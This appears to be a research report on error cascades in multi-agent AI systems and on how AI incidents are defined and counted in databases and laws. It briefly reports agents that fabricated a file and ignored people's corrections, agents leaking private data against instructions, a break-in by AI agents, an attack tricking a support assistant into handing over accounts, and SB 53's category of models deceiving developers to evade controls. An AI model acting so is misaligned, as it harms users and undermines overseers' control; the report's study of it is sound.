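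The estimates of *β* and *δ* also need some caution, because they come from 20 trials per arrangement and each curve was fitted to only four points. The estimates of *δ* were close to zero because the codeword had no meaning, so agents had no reason to correct it. When the researchers fitted the formula to false claims in realistic tasks, its typical error was about 17 percentage points.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker produced infection rates of 9.7% and 15.9%. The central agent reads all the workers' output and writes to all of them, so it can either spread an error or stop it from spreading.

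There is weaker evidence that errors are harder to correct later. Xie and colleagues counted 1.0 "polluted rounds" when someone intervened at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. But this measure adds up the erroneous material produced before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if a late correction worked as well as an early one.

### When errors fade

A notice in an agent's standing instructions is an unusual kind of error, because developers build agents to follow those instructions. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages, and these seldom reached the final result. The main exception was one framework on multi-step mathematics problems, where the false claim appeared in the final result in 46.7% of runs.

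Rewording the claims to seem more credible raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in five frameworks, and to between 32% and 52% in the sixth. So *β* depends on the wording of the claim as well as the framework, and presumably on the model too, although the paper does not name the language model the agents used.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that nobody planted, which are closer to everyday use. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using both reference facts and a language model as judge. The design also includes chains of five and seven agents and planted errors,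 but the paper gives results only for the two- and three-agent chains without planted errors.

In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Much of this improvement could come from ending with LLaMA-3-70B, the model that makes the fewest unsupported claims, rather than from each extra agent removing errors. The averages show that the main experiment always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last. The last agent's score matches LLaMA's average over the whole experiment to six decimal places.

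A further test that varied the order of the models helps to separate the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 went third, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on which model went first. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first itself. Its score was therefore about a fifth lower when it could read two earlier answers, whereas scores in the original chains fell by more than a third. Errors do seem to fade, but by less than the results from the original chains implied.

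The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed equally unsupported | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent dropped it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

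The error score falls when the next agent drops a false claim, even if that agent didn't notice it was false. Agents also drop true claims, which may be why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the error score improved. The 7.3% that got worse could also matter more than you would expect from their number, because the score gives a wrong date and a wrong dose the same weight.

### Shared inputs and single agents

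An error can enter a group of AI agents through one agent or through material that all of them read. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two routes. The study tested three Qwen language models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six arrangements of agents, on questions that required combining facts from several documents. The researchers ran each question through the group twice, once with a planted error and once without.

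A factual error in the shared input lowered the accuracy of the final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For example, when the 14-billion-parameter model ran in a mesh, such an error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%. An error in a single agent's input lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points on average.

This is close to a laboratory comparison of a common cause with a cascade, and the common cause did several times more damage. The comparison was unequal because more agents read the shared error directly, but common causes also reach more agents directly outside the laboratory. Checking shared material before anyone uses it therefore looks like a better use of effort than monitoring every message between agents, at least for factual errors of this kind.

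Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to use each agent's response to errors to predict how far an error would spread. They compared each agent's input and output with and without the planted error, scored each difference from 0 to 1, and estimated how much of an input difference reappears in the output. If the first agent in a chain passes on 0.8 of the difference and the second passes on 0.5, the predicted share of the original error that reaches the end is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If an error can take several routes, the method adds their contributions.

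The predictions ranked the experimental conditions from least to most vulnerable in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the measured results averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The best simpler method, which estimated the final error directly from the initial one, averaged 0.47. But the predicted sizes were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. So the technique can help someone choose between two designs, but it would be a poor basis for estimating losses.

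Even the ordering may be less reliable than it looks, because the language model that scored the differences had notes on which error the researchers had planted, though it was told to ignore them. The agents also all ran on models from one family, and groups that mix models may behave differently.

The same idea helps to find where an error began. The researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes in every agent's work. They succeeded 43% of the time when they looked only at how much each agent's work had changed, and 77% of the time when they subtracted the change that each agent would have inherited from earlier ones. The agent with the most visible damage is often just one that comes after the agent where the error began.

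### Failures in working systems

*Compound AI System Reliability* offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 34% of its 150 incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. For example, a routine update at one company changed how a search tool represented the documents in its index, but not how it represented questions. The tool kept returning documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

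That 34% is not the chance that an error will spread, because of how the incidents were selected. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies. To qualify, an incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented root cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to engineers on call. Errors that the next component corrected would rarely qualify, and neither would errors that nobody noticed or could explain. Both omissions are *selection effects*, distortions that arise because some events are more likely than others to be recorded. Leaving out corrected errors makes cascades look more common than they are, and leaving out unnoticed or unexplained errors probably hides some of the worst cascades.

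The second omission may be large, because 51% of the incidents involved *silent degradation*, in which the system kept passing its automatic checks while giving wrong results. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. A wrong answer can therefore spread much further than a crash before anyone notices it.

Reid and colleagues list conditions that make such failures more likely, which they call risk factors. They name three for errors that cascade between agents:

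- **Free-form messages.** Agents pass ordinary prose to each other, which gives an error many ways to look valid. A form with fixed fields would at least show that something is missing.
- **Shared models.** Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same mistakes.
- **No check on the whole task.** Each agent confirms that it did its own part, and nothing compares the final result with what the user asked for.

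One case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

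Running these agents on different models did not prevent the cascade. The repetition formula would also not capture everything that happened, because the error persisted in the file even when no agent was repeating it. The harm was small, with each agent losing more than eight hours, but a false entry in a company's customer records could persist in the same way.

Such groups were still uncommon in business in mid-2026, according to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. Coding tools launched teams of agents to work in parallel, but few organisations deliberately connected agents across departments. Many customer-facing systems had only one agent active at a time and passed on the full original request, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. The laboratory results therefore apply best to teams of coding agents today, and to other businesses only if they adopt similar designs.

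### Stopping the spread

Detecting an error achieves little if the next agent still receives it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims, checks them, blocks the false ones and returns them to the sender for correction. When the filter checked claims but didn't block them, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. The complete filter kept the claim out of 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was.

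A method can also block errors by preventing agents from completing their work. Two rival methods kept the false claim out in 79% and 76% of runs, but produced a usable result without it in only 11% and 16%. The new filter produced a usable result without the claim in 88% to 93% of runs. It needed more resources to run, and its strictest version used more than four times as much text per successful task as asking agents to review their own messages.

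*Compound AI System Reliability* also includes tests on a six-component system, with 100 trials for each of 23 faults. Without protection, a fault reached 3.8 components on average. Circuit breakers, which temporarily cut off a component after repeated failures, reduced the average to 0.4. The breakers had to monitor the quality of the output, because most AI components report success even when their answers are wrong. The tests covered only one system, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

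### From one system to several domains

All three experiments trace errors inside a technical system, from one false or unsupported statement to another or to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues allow one type of error to predict another, such as a factual error leading to an irrelevant answer. But both are failures of the system at its task, whereas a cascade from a privacy harm to fraud involves different victims and a criminal who decides to act.

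Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents revealed private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising meetings, despite instructions to protect it. Free-form messages contribute both to these leaks and to cascading errors, so they are a shared *contributing factor*, a condition that helps to cause a harm but is not enough to cause it alone. A company whose agents exchange free-form messages might well suffer both harms without either causing the other.

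Some findings probably carry over to harm that spreads between domains. A central point that many others depend on deserves the most protection, and a check needs to be able to block the problems it finds. The rates of spread are unlikely to carry over, because agents in these groups receive each other's messages automatically and mostly act on them at once. By contrast, a thief who steals a customer list has to find a buyer for it, and the customers may hang up when scammers call.

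An experiment on how harm spreads between domains would need to measure each harm separately and switch the first on and off. For the bank, researchers could give volunteers fictional accounts and ask them to judge a series of calls, some genuine and some fraudulent. One randomly chosen group would receive fraudulent calls that used leaked account details. Another would receive the same calls with only the information a fraudster could find elsewhere. The difference in losses between the groups would show how much the leak helped the fraudsters.

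A third group could test for a common cause. The leak would still happen, but the researchers would replace the stolen details with useless ones before the calls began. If losses were higher than in a group with no leak, something other than the stolen details would have to connect the two harms. For example, the faulty model that leaked the records might also be writing the fraudsters' scripts.

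Such a study would have to be much larger than the ones on agents. Suppose 2% of volunteers lose money without the leaked details and 4% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 1,140 people. Volunteers who know they are in a study may also be more suspicious than customers at home, which would make losses rarer and require even larger groups.

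Even a successful experiment would measure only how much leaked data helps someone who has already decided to commit fraud. It could not measure how often leaks reach such people or how long that takes, because both depend on criminals whom researchers cannot recruit. Evidence on both has to come from records of real incidents.

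## Where does one incident end and the next begin?

Anyone counting compound incidents in these records must first decide what one incident is. Depending on that choice, the same events can count as one compound incident or hundreds of single-domain incidents.

Suppose a language model confuses people with similar names, and six organisations use it over six months. Two clinics send 40 patients somebody else's medical letters, which is a privacy harm. Three lenders turn down 300 applicants because the model attaches other people's debts to them. Most of those applicants come from communities where many families share a few surnames, so this is discrimination. A news search service spreads misinformation by naming 10 innocent people as criminals. The press publishes 25 articles: 4 about the clinics, 6 about the lenders, 14 about the news service, and 1 about the flaw itself that covers all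 three sectors.

| Unit of counting | Incidents | Compound incidents | Most common domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | All three equal |
| Deployment (one organisation's use of the model) | 6 | 0 | Discrimination (3 of 6) |
| Victim | 350 | 0 | Discrimination (300 of 350) |
| Report | 25 | 1 | Misinformation (15 of 25) |

The share of compound incidents is 100%, zero, zero or 4%, depending on the unit counted, and all four figures are correct. The zero for victims assumes that no patient was also a rejected applicant. The unit also changes which domain looks like the biggest problem, because journalists wrote most about the harm with the fewest victims.

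Counting by model makes this case compound because the same flaw caused the harm in each sector, even though no harm spread from one sector to another. Counting by model can also hide a cascade. When the bank's chatbot leaked records and criminals then cloned a voice with a different AI system, this method would give two incidents, each in a single domain.

### What the definitions include

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and lists the boundaries of an incident among the unsolved problems. The differences between definitions that matter most here are whether near misses count, how directly the AI has to cause the harm, and whether a series of events can be one incident.

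| Definition | Near misses | Indirect harm | Series of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "incident" | Count | Counts if an AI system is "implicated" | Not mentioned |
| OECD: "AI incident" | Count as hazards instead | Counts | Counts |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Do not count | Counts | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | One type of event counts without harm | AI must "materially contribute" to a catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk must arise from a "single incident" |
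| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue compiled mainly from news stories. Its definition of an incident is the broadest on near misses, and one of its early entries is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AI Act's definition requires actual harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

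SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires harm for three of its four types of critical safety incident. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own thresholds, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, but legislators replaced them with California's definition.

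SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a "single incident". Whether the law covers a disaster could therefore depend on what counts as one incident. A model that contributed to 60 deaths in one accident would pass the threshold, but 60 deaths spread across separate accidents involving the same flaw might not.

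The AI Act leaves similar questions open. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Its examples of indirect harm include a doctor making a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. In each example, only one person or organisation acts between the AI's output and the harm. A leak that leads to fraud involves a thief, a buyer and a caller, and the draft does not settle how far along such a chain a provider has to look.

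The draft also makes breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The scale again depends on what counts as one incident, because the faulty model affected 300 loan applicants in total but perhaps only 100 at each lender.

The Act has a category for harm that spreads across countries, called "widespread infringement". It can cover the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three EU countries. According to the draft, a provider must report such an infringement under Article 73 only if it also qualifies as a serious incident. The category therefore shortens the deadline for reporting these incidents from the usual 15 days to 2, but it does not turn many small incidents into a serious one.

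### When the laws apply

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law is due to follow in January 2027. The timing in the EU is less clear. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. An amending law postponed the main duties for such systems; it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

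Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The duty to report is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the duty may have little practical effect until December 2027.

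Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

### Small harms that add up

Aggregate harm fits these definitions badly, because each case may be too minor to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart for deciding when an incident needs a response from several countries, and tries it on ten cases. One step scores the severity of harm in ten categories, such as privacy and financial loss. A score of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category is enough to escalate the case.

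Two of the cases involved aggregate harm. In one, thousands of people acting separately in January 2026 used X's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3. They score all the images together at 4 to 5 in their discussion but at 3 in their test results. In the test, the case qualified for escalation because the harm had crossed borders, with regulators in 12 jurisdictions investigating.

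The other case was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues again give two scores, 3 in one part of the paper and 4 in another. These inconsistencies make the test weak evidence for any particular threshold, but they illustrate how hard it is to add up such harms without an agreed method, especially on a scale that measures severe harm mainly by tangible outcomes.

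OpenAI's figure does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some users would have been ill anyway. It may be impossible to know whether ChatGPT harmed a particular user. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing groups instead, to see whether harm is more common than usual among users whose conversations follow a certain pattern.

This case also has no clear beginning or end. An international alert based on continuing harm would never end, but if continuing harm doesn't qualify, there would never be an alert. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and responding when the figure rises well above it, as financial regulators do with fraud. With 800 million weekly users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean another 240,000 people with such signs. This method would detect a sudden deterioration, but it would also accept the existing level as normal, and each developer currently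 sets its own normal level.

The scoring also handles compound incidents poorly because it gives each category its own score and doesn't combine them. An incident that scores 3 for privacy, 3 for civil rights and 3 for toxic content therefore gets no further at this step than one that scores 3 for privacy alone.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule for combining incidents that are individually too small to report. A ban can avoid this problem for some harms. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Nobody then has to decide how many images amount to a serious incident. But legislators can ban only what they can define in advance, and conversations that worsen someone's mental illness are much harder to define.

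### How financial regulators combine incidents

EU financial regulation already has a rule for adding up small incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major IT incidents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a firm has to treat smaller incidents as one major incident if all three of these conditions hold:

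- They happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt. The rule exists because repeated small failures can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

Suppose a faulty update interrupts a bank's payment service three times in four months. Each interruption affects a different 40,000 customers and costs the bank €40,000. No single interruption exceeds the thresholds of 100,000 customers or €100,000, but together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000. Since payments are a critical service and the totals exceed two thresholds, the bank has to report a major incident.

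The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) has a nearly identical rule for cybersecurity incidents, but it requires the combined incidents to meet a criterion for financial loss. The rule covers cloud providers, data centres, search engines and social networks, among others, so some companies that run or distribute AI already have to combine certain incidents.

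Gomez and colleagues propose a version for AI that can also combine incidents at different companies. It uses three kinds of shared root cause, each with its own time limit:

- **Technical** (about 30 days): the incidents involve the same model, training data or other component.
- **Contextual** (about 60 days): different systems have similar uses or affect similar people, as companion chatbots do.
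- **Capability** (about 90 days): different models behave in the same harmful way, for example by flattering users.

Neither rule would necessarily combine the harms from the model that confuses names. DORA would require each lender to check only its own incidents, and it would not cover the clinics. The proposal for AI could include everyone, but if the clinics' errors came to light in January and the lenders' in March, they would fall outside the 30-day limit for a shared model. A six-month limit would work better when errors are discovered slowly, but it would also combine more unrelated incidents.

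Both rules also rely on a common cause, which makes them less useful for cascades. A faulty link to a database caused the bank's leak, while the frauds happened because criminals bought the stolen list. An investigator could trace the leak and the frauds back to the same faulty link, but a firm that compared only immediate causes would count them as separate incidents. If an incident database groups incidents because they share a root cause, its records cannot be used as evidence that compound incidents usually have common causes.

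### How databases turn reports into incidents

Public databases mostly start from news articles, so they face this problem earlier, when they group reports into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports that the database's editors had sorted more than 3,000 reports into some 750 incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the decision process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since some children went into foster care. The editors recorded a single incident, though they could have recorded one for each family. They also record some harms to society as a whole. One entry covers the claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud mostly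 to people who already doubted the result.

The AIID classes repeated failures as *variants*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Its example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If the system misidentified one Palestinian, that would be an incident, and each further misidentification would be a variant of it. This saves the editors from investigating every case separately.

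Variants work less well for compound harm because a case must cause similar harm to count as a variant. If the editors applied the rule strictly to the model that confuses names, they would record three incidents, one each for privacy, discrimination and misinformation, and list the other cases as variants. They could still choose to record everything together, but the rule tends to separate harms by domain even when they share a cause.

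Automated databases make the same decisions without an editor. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. A language model extracted details from each report, such as the people involved, the AI system, the place and the outcome. The software then found up to 300 similar reports for each one, half by comparing full texts and half by comparing the extracted details. A second model estimated whether each pair described the same incident.

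The last step, grouping matched reports into incidents, made the most difference. In an early version, if report A matched B and B matched C, the software put all three in one incident even if A and C did not match. A few wrong matches could therefore connect unrelated events, and one "incident" grew to more than 260,000 reports, almost the entire collection. In the final version, a report can join a group only if it matches every report already in it.

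This stricter rule has the opposite weakness of splitting single incidents. In a test on reports that human editors had already grouped into 351 incidents, RiskNet produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. Splitting an incident can put its different harms into separate records, so it probably makes compound incidents look rarer than they are.

The matching may also be biased against compound incidents. The software partly relies on whether two reports describe the same type of harm, so it will probably be less likely to match one newspaper's report of the leak at a bank with another's report of the fraud. Zhang and colleagues do not test for this bias, and their overall accuracy figures would not reveal it. Measuring accuracy separately for incidents that human editors had assigned to several domains would be a useful check.

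Time limits have a similar effect. According to Gomez and colleagues, the OECD's automated monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A fraud that begins months after a leak would therefore probably get its own record.

### Narrow records, broad records and links between them

Narrow units suit legal reporting duties. If an incident is one failure at one organisation, it is fairly clear who must report it and when the 15 days begin. If it spans three sectors and six months, each organisation could reasonably wait for another to report. Narrow units also make counts easier to compare, because a broad incident has no natural limit. Someone could count every false statement by every language model as one incident called "language models make things up", much as RiskNet's early version grouped nearly everything it had.

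Defining incidents broadly makes patterns visible. Each clinic in the example might see 20 misdirected letters and blame a clerk, while somebody who sees all six deployments would suspect the model. Gomez and colleagues describe a Russian influence campaign that the AIID records as four incidents. Intelligence analysts and journalists connected them, which no AI developer could have done from its own data. The choice of unit also determines whether harm looks serious enough to act on, since the same events can be counted as "one serious incident or ten thousand minor ones".

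Linked records could serve both purposes. Each narrow incident would keep its own entry. Links between entries would show that two incidents involved the same model or had the same root cause, or that one supplied the means for the other. Analysts could then count entries individually or in linked groups. In the bank case, the leak and each fraud would have separate entries, and a link would show that the fraudsters had used the stolen list.

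The AIID's numbering already provides one kind of link between incidents, because a variant's number includes the number of the original incident. But a variant belongs to only one incident, whereas a fraud may need one link to the leak that supplied the data and another to frauds by the same gang. Each link would also need a note of the evidence for it, since it is much easier to establish that two incidents involved the same model than that one made the other possible.

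The main obstacle is access to information. A developer can find incidents that share its own model, but only an organisation with records from many companies can find the rest. Gomez and colleagues therefore expect this work to need a central body, and cite an analysis in which more than a third of recent incidents had no known developer. Famous cases would also collect more links than obscure ones because more people had investigated them. This selection effect would make well-publicised harms look more connected than others. A database could reduce it by recording when someone has looked for a connection and found none.

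## How often do incident records show several kinds of harm at once?

None of the main studies of AI incident records reports what share of incidents involve harm in more than one of the seven risk domains. Several publish figures on some kind of overlap, but those figures depend largely on the rules for labelling incidents. Labellers will count no incidents as compound if they must choose one domain for each, and nearly all if they must record two harms.

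### How many labels an incident can have

The MIT AI Incident Tracker (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026) uses language models to classify the incidents in the AIID. RiskNet, the database built automatically from news reports, also uses a model to label incidents. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) labelled 499 incidents by hand. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) labelled 9,001 incidents with language models to check whether companies had warned investors about such risks. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children.

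| Dataset | Harms per incident | Causes per incident |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's tracker | One domain, plus a severity score in each of ten categories of harm | One label each for who caused it, whether on purpose, and when |
| RiskNet (Zhang and colleagues) | One or more domains | One label that combines the same three points |
| Li and colleagues | Up to two harms from a list of 41 | Every "failure mode" that applies, from a list of 14 |
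| Allmendinger and colleagues | One subdomain, plus every type of damage that occurred, from a list of nine | Only the layer where harm first arose |
| Jiao and colleagues | One harm to an individual and one to society | One failure mode |

Even if everyone treated the leak at the bank and the fraud that followed as one incident, the tracker would list it under either privacy or malicious actors. RiskNet could show both domains, but its single causal label would have to describe either the AI system's unintentional leak or the fraud people committed on purpose. Li and colleagues record at most the two most severe harms, so they would probably leave out the customers' loss of trust.

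Allmendinger and colleagues distinguish three layers where harm can arise: the system's own behaviour, people's interaction with it, and society at large. Recording only the first leaves out how the harm spread. Their instructions also classify an attack on an AI system as a security failure "even where data leaked as a consequence". In April 2026, for example, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. They defaced some accounts and offered others for sale. The incident record lists economic and reputational damage, but its only risk type is a security vulnerability, so a count of risk types would miss the theft that the vulnerability made possible.

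### A lower limit from RiskNet

RiskNet is the closest to a direct measure of this, because each incident in it can be assigned to several of the seven domains. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the share of incidents with more than one domain, but a rough lower limit can be estimated from their accuracy tests.

Experts labelled 2,285 incidents, starting from a language model's suggestions. The researchers then tested several models on a fifth of these incidents. For each domain, a model had to decide whether it applied. One model made the wrong decision 25.2% of the time, which is 7 × 0.2523, or about 1.77 errors per incident. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missing and wrongly added labels, was 0.59. Together, the two figures determine how many labels it got right:

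correct labels per incident = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)) = 0.5896 × 1.77 / (2 × 0.4104) ≈ 1.27

A model can't get more labels right than the experts assigned, so the experts must have assigned at least 1.27 domains per incident on average. If no incident had more than two domains, at least 27% had two, but the share could be lower if some had three or more. Similar arithmetic for the model with the fewest errors puts the average at no more than about 2.1 domains per incident.

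Records with multiple domains were fairly common in this test set. It is less certain that records with multiple harms were equally common, because the experts may have kept some unnecessary suggestions from the language model. The benchmark labels are public, so anyone could replace this estimate with an exact count.

### Overlap that the rules create

The study of children has the highest figure, with 1,219 of its 1,331 incidents (92%) recorded as having both an individual and a societal harm. But the researchers looked for one of each in every incident, so the 92% mostly shows how often reports had enough detail to fill in both fields.

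The two labels often describe a single event. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded both a loss of freedom for the student and an erosion of due process for society. The most common pairing in their data also joins two closely related categories, harm to a child's dignity or identity and harmful content that circulates more widely. When pupils make fake nude images of a classmate and share them around the school, the incident fits both categories.

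The same rules can hide a sequence of different harms. In one case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after talking to a chatbot character for months. The record lists loss of life as the individual harm and damage to public health as the societal harm. His relationship with the chatbot is recorded only as a failure mode, under misleading design or overreliance. In the seven-domain scheme, that dependence could count as a separate harm, which would make the incident compound for a different reason.

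Jiao and colleagues warn that their pairings show association, not causation. Two people labelled 150 of the incidents to test consistency, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

### Harms, failures and groups of people

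Li and colleagues mainly report how harms pair with failure modes. These are some of the common combinations:

| Category of harm | Failure mode | Typical incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Malicious use | Somebody impersonates a company executive |
| Political and economic | Malicious use | A deepfake spreads a false story about a politician |
| Psychological | Malicious use | Somebody makes pornographic images of a person without their knowledge |
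| Financial and business | Malicious use | Criminals use a deepfake for a scam or extortion |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Hallucination | A lawyer presents invented information in court |
| Privacy and security | Problematic data collection | A developer trains a model on personal data from the internet |

The first four rows mostly involve deepfakes. Many of those incidents would fall under malicious actors in the seven-domain scheme, so an incident with two harms on this list could still have only one domain. For example, when criminals imitate an executive to obtain a payment, the same fraud causes an autonomy harm (the impersonation) and a financial harm (the lost money).

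The number of failure modes per incident is easier to estimate. Li and colleagues assigned 557 failure modes to 499 incidents. If every incident had at least one, at most 58 incidents, or 12%, had more than one. That figure may be too low, because news reports often leave out technical details. In the case of the invented court material, for example, the model made something up and the lawyer submitted it without checking. Li and colleagues conclude that the harm required both failures. Because both contributed to the same harm, they don't show whether the incident also caused another.

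Li and colleagues have published their labels for every incident, so readers could calculate the share with two harms. That share would be hard to compare with RiskNet's, however, because Li and colleagues assign at most two harms to each incident and choose from a much longer list.

A single incident can also harm more than one group of people. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, sorted 962 incidents from the AIID by the groups they affected. Members of the public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. These shares total 108%, so even allowing for rounding, at least 3% of incidents must have harmed more than one of the three groups.

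The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of groups with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of incidents that harmed both groups by the number that harmed at least one. Suppose 30 incidents harmed users and 30 harmed vulnerable people, including 10 that harmed both. Then 50 incidents harmed at least one group, and the index is 10/50, or 0.2.

A high index can reflect harm to different people or to the same people counted in two groups. Richards and colleagues found that when an incident harmed both users and vulnerable people, these were often different people. For example, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies, which could upset any user and also harm minorities who never used it. When an incident harmed both vulnerable people and the public, they were often the same people. A schoolchild, for instance, counts as vulnerable because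 of their age and as a member of the public because they can't avoid going to school. Neither kind of overlap shows that an incident caused more than one kind of harm.

### The rise in severe harm across categories

The tracker's severity scores provide the only trend over time. According to MIT's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Over the past five years, malicious actors have accounted for a growing share of these incidents.

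The number of incidents with several severe harms can rise without their share of all incidents rising. If a database grows from 100 incidents to 200, and the number with several severe harms grows from 20 to 40, the share is still 20%. Changes in what journalists report could also affect the trend. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the tracker as indicative and to check them by other means.

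The categories also differ from risk domains. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian and hits a shop window, the tracker can score both physical harm and property damage, though both result from one system failure. Conversely, a privacy breach that leads to fraud might score highly only for financial loss. The trend is therefore better evidence about the variety of damage than about compound incidents as this report defines them.

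### The reliability pilot

In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study of how well language models assign the tracker's labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, using only the original reports and the instructions given to the models. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which MIT compared with the answers of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

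For labels with a natural order, such as severity, MIT measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*. This method squares the size of each disagreement, so scores of 1 and 4 count nine times as much as scores of 2 and 3. It then compares the total with what would be expected if each reviewer had given the same scores in random order:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

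A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for severity ("fair" agreement by a common convention) and 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU AI Act ("moderate"). Their disagreements about severity were therefore 69% as large as chance would produce. The trend in severe harm depends on these severity scores, so the evidence for it is weak.

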